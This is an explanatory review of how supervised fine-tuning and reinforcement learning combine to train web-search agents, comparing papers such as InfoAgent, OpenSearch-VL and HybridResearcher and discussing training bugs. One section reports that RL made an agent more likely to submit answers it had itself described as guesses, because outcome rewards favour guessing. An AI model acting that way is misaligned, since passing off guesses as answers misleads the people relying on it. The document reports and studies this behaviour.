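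RL needs some successes to reinforce. Before Zhang and colleagues trained it to create InfoAgent, Qwen3-14B answered only 1.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly. If every training question were that hard, about 8% of GRPO groups of eight would contain a correct attempt, and the rest would teach the model nothing. SFT on 14,000 trajectories from OpenAI's o3 raised the score to 4.7%. At that rate, about 32% of groups would contain a correct attempt. For RL, Zhang and colleagues then kept only the questions that the SFT model solved in one to three of four attempts. At a success rate of 25%, about 90% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect attempts.

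The length of the demonstrations also affects how long the agent keeps searching. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on trajectories with fewer than ten tool calls and another on longer ones. The first made 8.8 calls per BrowseComp question and scored 2.8%, while the second made 37.1 calls and scored 7.1%. However, the second model ran out of context space on 80% of the questions and had to answer with what it had found.

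### A recipe step by step

*OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of building an agent that answers questions about images. The agent can search by text or image, and it can crop, sharpen, enlarge or straighten a picture and read the text in it.

1. **Questions.** A program follows two to four links between Wikipedia articles and writes a question about the last one. Suppose the path runs from a bridge to its designer to the designer's birthplace. The finished question shows a photograph of the bridge, describes the designer only vaguely, and asks for a fact about the town. The researchers add questions from three public datasets, then discard any that a 32-billion-parameter model can answer without tools or with a single image search.
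2. **Demonstrations.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempts each question five times with the real tools. One model checks the answers and another checks the reasoning and tool use. This leaves 36,592 trajectories with an average of 6.3 tool calls.
3. **SFT.** The model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the tool calls, but not the text that the tools return.
4. **RL.** The model practises on 8,000 other questions for about 200 steps of GRPO.

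The RL reward is

$$r=r_{\mathrm{format}}\times\big(0.8\,r_{\mathrm{answer}}+0.2\,r_{\mathrm{query}}\big)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{format}}$ is the share of steps with the correct format, $r_{\mathrm{answer}}$ is 1 or 0, and $r_{\mathrm{query}}$ is another model's rating of the queries from 0 to 1. An attempt with perfect format and a query rating of 0.5 earns 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong.

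Long attempts often break down when one tool error leads to another. After three errors in a row, the training program ignores everything from the first of them onwards. If the attempt's advantage is negative, the program also sets it to zero, so that the update doesn't penalise good searches made before the breakdown. This addresses part of the credit assignment problem described earlier.

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three test sets after each kind of training.

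| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7% |
| SFT | 64.6% |
| SFT, then plain GRPO | 67.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO that ignores text after a breakdown | 69.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO with both changes | 71.8% |

SFT added 10.9 points and the full RL stage another 7.2. In Chen, Feng and colleagues' main results, the finished model averages 71.1% on the same three sets, so differences of a point between RL variants may not mean much. The gain credited to each stage also depends on the order of training, because SFT came first and gave the model basic skills that it might have learned more slowly through RL. The comparison has no model trained with RL alone.

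How much SFT helped depended on the questions used in the demonstrations. When the researchers left names in the questions instead of replacing them with vague descriptions, the SFT model averaged 54.3%, barely above the untrained model. If a question includes the intermediate names, the demonstrator can skip most of the search, so the model learns little about searching from the demonstration.

*Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) follows the same order for text search. The team took demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 and, when several attempts at a question succeeded, kept only the shortest. In the RL stage, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

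### Skipping the first stage

Zhang and colleagues also trained InfoAgent with RL alone. The table compares the percentage accuracy of this run with that of others. The finished agent scored higher than the version used for the comparison, so the two rows marked "test run" are the fairest pair.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10.4 | 20.0 |
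| SFT only | 4.7 | 17.0 | 28.0 |
| RL only (test run) | 3.0 | 15.8 | 33.3 |
| SFT, then RL (test run) | 10.0 | 18.7 | 35.3 |
| SFT, then RL (finished agent) | 15.3 | 29.2 | 40.4 |

The cold start helped most on BrowseComp, where it more than tripled the score. On xbench-DeepSearch it added only two points, and RL alone beat SFT alone. RL alone made the agent search more than before, but it still made only 9.7 calls per BrowseComp question, compared with 33.5 for the agent trained with both SFT and RL, and it repeated the same query more often.

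The comparison may exaggerate the need for SFT. Zhang and colleagues chose the RL questions to be moderately difficult for the SFT model. The same questions would be harder for a model without SFT, which might have learned more from an easier set.

In March 2025, R1-Searcher, Search-R1 and ReSearch all succeeded without demonstrations, partly because their questions were easier. With prompting alone, Search-R1's starting model averaged 23.9% on its seven test sets. At that success rate, about three-quarters of groups of five attempts at a question would contain both right and wrong answers. The agents also needed only a few searches per question, so they could find a complete solution by chance. R1-Searcher's first training stage partly substituted for a cold start by rewarding searching and correct format regardless of the answer.

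RL without SFT does not always work well, even on easy questions. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on Natural Questions with a retriever set up like Search-R1's. When they applied RL without SFT, the share of validly formatted output fell and more responses hit the length limit. They show this with training curves rather than test scores, so it isn't clear how much accuracy suffered.

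The tool format is the most obvious possible reason this run struggled where Search-R1 succeeded. Search-R1's model only had to put a plain query between two tags. The ACLArena model had to write a structured object containing a function name and arguments, which one misplaced character can make unreadable. The projects also used different base models and RL algorithms, which could also explain the difference.

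A cold start can also do harm. Yu and colleagues' survey of SFT cites experiments on models that reason about images, where SFT helped later RL mainly when the starting model was weak and could hurt when it was strong. In other studies in the survey, an early SFT checkpoint was a better starting point than a later one. This fits Chu and colleagues' navigation task, where RL could not fix a model that had had too much SFT.

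### How much RL adds after SFT

The table shows the reported accuracy, in per cent, of four agents before and after the RL stage. The last agent, HybridResearcher (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *HYBRIDRESEARCHER*), learned to combine web searches with database queries.

| Agent | BrowseComp, SFT | BrowseComp, SFT and RL | BrowseComp-ZH, SFT | BrowseComp-ZH, SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2 (30B) | 24.4 | 35.3 | 28.3 | 44.1 |
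| InfoAgent (14B) | 4.7 | 15.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepDive (9B) | 5.6 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| HybridResearcher (4B) | 36.8 | 38.9 | – | – |

WebSailor-V2 and InfoAgent gained more than ten points on both tests, while DeepDive hardly changed. A weak start cannot fully explain DeepDive's result, because InfoAgent began with similar scores.

The practice questions are a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues sampled trajectories from both training sets and found an average of 20.3 tool calls per trajectory in InfoAgent's and 9.5 in DeepDive's. DeepDive's questions may therefore have done less to encourage long searches. But the two agents also differed in size, base model and search tools, and nobody has trained one on the other's questions.

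Yoon and colleagues ran a cleaner test of question choice. They started with about 21,000 questions that their earlier attempts had not solved and picked 700, removing ambiguous questions and those that preliminary attempts always or never solved. With the same RL method, training on the 700 questions raised average accuracy on their main test from 23.8% after SFT to 27.2%, while training on the full set lowered it to 21.0%. RL on badly chosen questions can therefore be worse than stopping after SFT. In the small set, 71% of groups had enough variation in reward to contribute to an update, compared with 38% in the full set.

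*WebSailor-V2* (2025) similarly argues that good data and a stable training environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. If a search tool fails at random, a sensible query can end in a wrong answer, and the reinforcement learning update will then discourage that query. The large gain is consistent with this view but doesn't isolate the cause.

### What changes in the agent's behaviour

Yoon and colleagues measured what each stage changed by giving each model eight attempts at 120 of HybridResearcher's questions. One question describes French Guiana through clues about its coast and a border dispute, then asks for its rank by GDP per capita among French overseas departments. The agent has to identify the place on the web before it can query the database. Other questions start with the database or use both sources independently.

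| Measure | Untrained | SFT | SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one attempt | 7.7% | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| Questions solved at least once in eight attempts | 37 | 71 | 73 |
| Searches per attempt | 38.6 | 22.1 | 18.7 |
| Pages opened per attempt | 7.0 | 9.9 | 14.3 |
| Exact repeats of a query per attempt | – | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Queries with a phrase in quotation marks | – | 41.4% | 48.8% |

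SFT taught the model to search less and read more. It also fixed a more basic fault in the untrained model, which ended half of its attempts without an answer, mostly because it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In one case, its last turn had 1,564 sentences, only 38 of which were distinct.

RL continued the move from searching to reading, and made queries slightly longer, more specific and less repetitive. The model also made better use of what it found. On questions that ended with a web search, it was right in 27.2% of the attempts where the correct answer had appeared in its search results, up from 18.5% after SFT. But RL increased the number of questions solved at least once by only two, so it mainly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve.

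Repetition fell because RL penalised it directly, not as a by-product of rewarding correct answers. The training program stopped any attempt that kept repeating queries and gave it a reward of zero. In a run without this and similar rules, 49% of questions had repeated calls instead of 11%, the agent made 76 calls per question instead of 55, and accuracy was 25.6%.

RL also made the agent more likely to submit answers it had described as guesses. Yoon and colleagues searched the text just before each answer for phrases that mentioned a lack of time, the effort already spent, or a guess. They found such phrases before 82.0% of the RL model's wrong answers and 48.7% of its correct ones. After SFT alone, the figures were 70.5% and 45.2%. The RL model's median attempt used 41 of its 300 permitted turns, so time was not short.

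The model could have picked up the habit from its demonstrations, since 28.6% of those for questions that needed both sources contained such phrases. RL then gave the model no incentive to drop the habit, because an outcome reward favours guessing over admitting that it has no answer. Yoon and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as incorrect when grading the test, and did not measure how often the agent would abstain if allowed to. Making the agent search longer may not help. When an agent kept searching after first writing such a phrase, its final answer was no more likely to be right than the one it already had at that point.

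### Letting a teacher score the learner's attempts

On-policy distillation, which Tencent used to protect its search agent's other abilities, combines features of SFT and RL.

| Method | Who writes the trajectory | Feedback on each token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A teacher or another source | Make this token more likely |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | How likely the teacher was to write it |
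| Outcome-reward RL | The learner | A score based on the final answer |

The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\Big]$$

Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the learner's own attempt, so the learner can learn how to continue even after a badly worded query.

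Wang and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had lost much of its search ability. The model scored 45.2% on Natural Questions after training on search, but only 14.6% after further training on customer service for an online shop. They used the earlier version as the teacher and the later one as the learner.

Training collapsed with the loss above. Every response ran to the length limit and the score fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that this form of the KL divergence lets the learner drop good alternatives. Suppose the teacher gives two queries a probability of 0.5 each, and the learner gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The loss is 0.64. Swapping the learner and teacher in the divergence would raise it to 1.61, and it would grow without limit as the learner's probability for the second query approached zero. The second explanation is that the teacher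 gave very low probability to some of the learner's tokens for ending a response, so the learner stopped producing them. This better explains why the responses ran to the length limit.

Their remedy adds the swapped divergence wherever the teacher's prediction of the next token is uncertain. With this change, the learner reached 48.4% on Natural Questions, slightly above its teacher. Wang and colleagues say it largely kept its customer-service skills, but its success rate on the shop tasks it had trained on fell from 34.0% to 15.8%. Four of its other scores are identical to those given for a different method in the same paper, which may be a copying error.

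In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues started from a model that had been trained on mathematics, search, customer service and instruction-following in turn, and compared two ways of restoring the skills it had lost. In one, the model from each earlier stage served as the teacher for its own subject. In the other, they used SFT to train the model on correct trajectories generated by four separately trained specialist models.

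| Model | Natural Questions | Multi-hop search | Customer service | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 33.5 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 45.2 | 32.8 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| SFT on specialists' trajectories | 48.3 | 38.0 | 22.3 | 53.6 |

SFT restored more search skill than on-policy distillation but badly damaged instruction-following, even though its data included over 225,000 instruction-following trajectories. Distillation kept the other skills nearly intact. SFT had the advantage of a better search teacher, which scored 49.9% on Natural Questions, but it also ran for 1,000 steps, against 100 for distillation, so the longer training may have caused some of the damage.

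### When a software bug weakens the baseline

Other researchers combine SFT and RL in a single stage, for example by placing expert solutions among the model's own attempts in a GRPO group. Several papers reported that these mixed methods beat SFT followed by RL in mathematics. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT models used for comparison.

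The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training programs split each batch into parts and add up the gradients before changing the weights. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the first part's gradient, so the model learned from a fraction of its data. The other bug made a program called OpenRLHF average the loss within each part and then across the parts, so each token in a part with 100 tokens to learn counted nine times as much as each token in a part with 900.

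Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT on about 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The model averaged 48.3% on six tests with both bugs present, 53.4% with the DeepSpeed bug fixed and 54.0% with both fixed. The SFT baseline for one of the mixed methods instead used a learning rate ten times lower and other weak settings, which lowered its score by about as much as the bugs did.

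With a correct SFT stage, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on mathematics, compared with 53.2% for the best mixed method. The gap was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 43.7% against 21.5%, probably because Llama had learned less mathematics beforehand. After SFT, Llama received about 60% of the possible reward at the start of RL, whereas its reward started near zero with the mixed methods. On three tests outside mathematics, however, Qwen did better with the best mixed method, averaging 62.5% compared with 59.9% for SFT followed by RL.

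RL after the corrected SFT raised Qwen's average by 4.8 points in mathematics and by 7.5 points on the tests outside it. About 70% of the second gain came from GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 24.6% to 40.6%. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so the SFT model was scoring no better than chance, and RL may have partly restored its ability to give a usable answer. The larger gain outside mathematics therefore may not show that RL generalises better.

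Limozin and colleagues did not test search agents, so their results don't show that any search comparison is wrong. But the affected software is common in this field. Chen, Feng and colleagues used LLaMA-Factory for OpenSearch-VL's SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues list LLaMA-Factory as vulnerable to both bugs, though the DeepSpeed bug appears only in the memory-saving mode. If either bug weakened an agent's SFT stage, the RL stage would appear to add more than it did.
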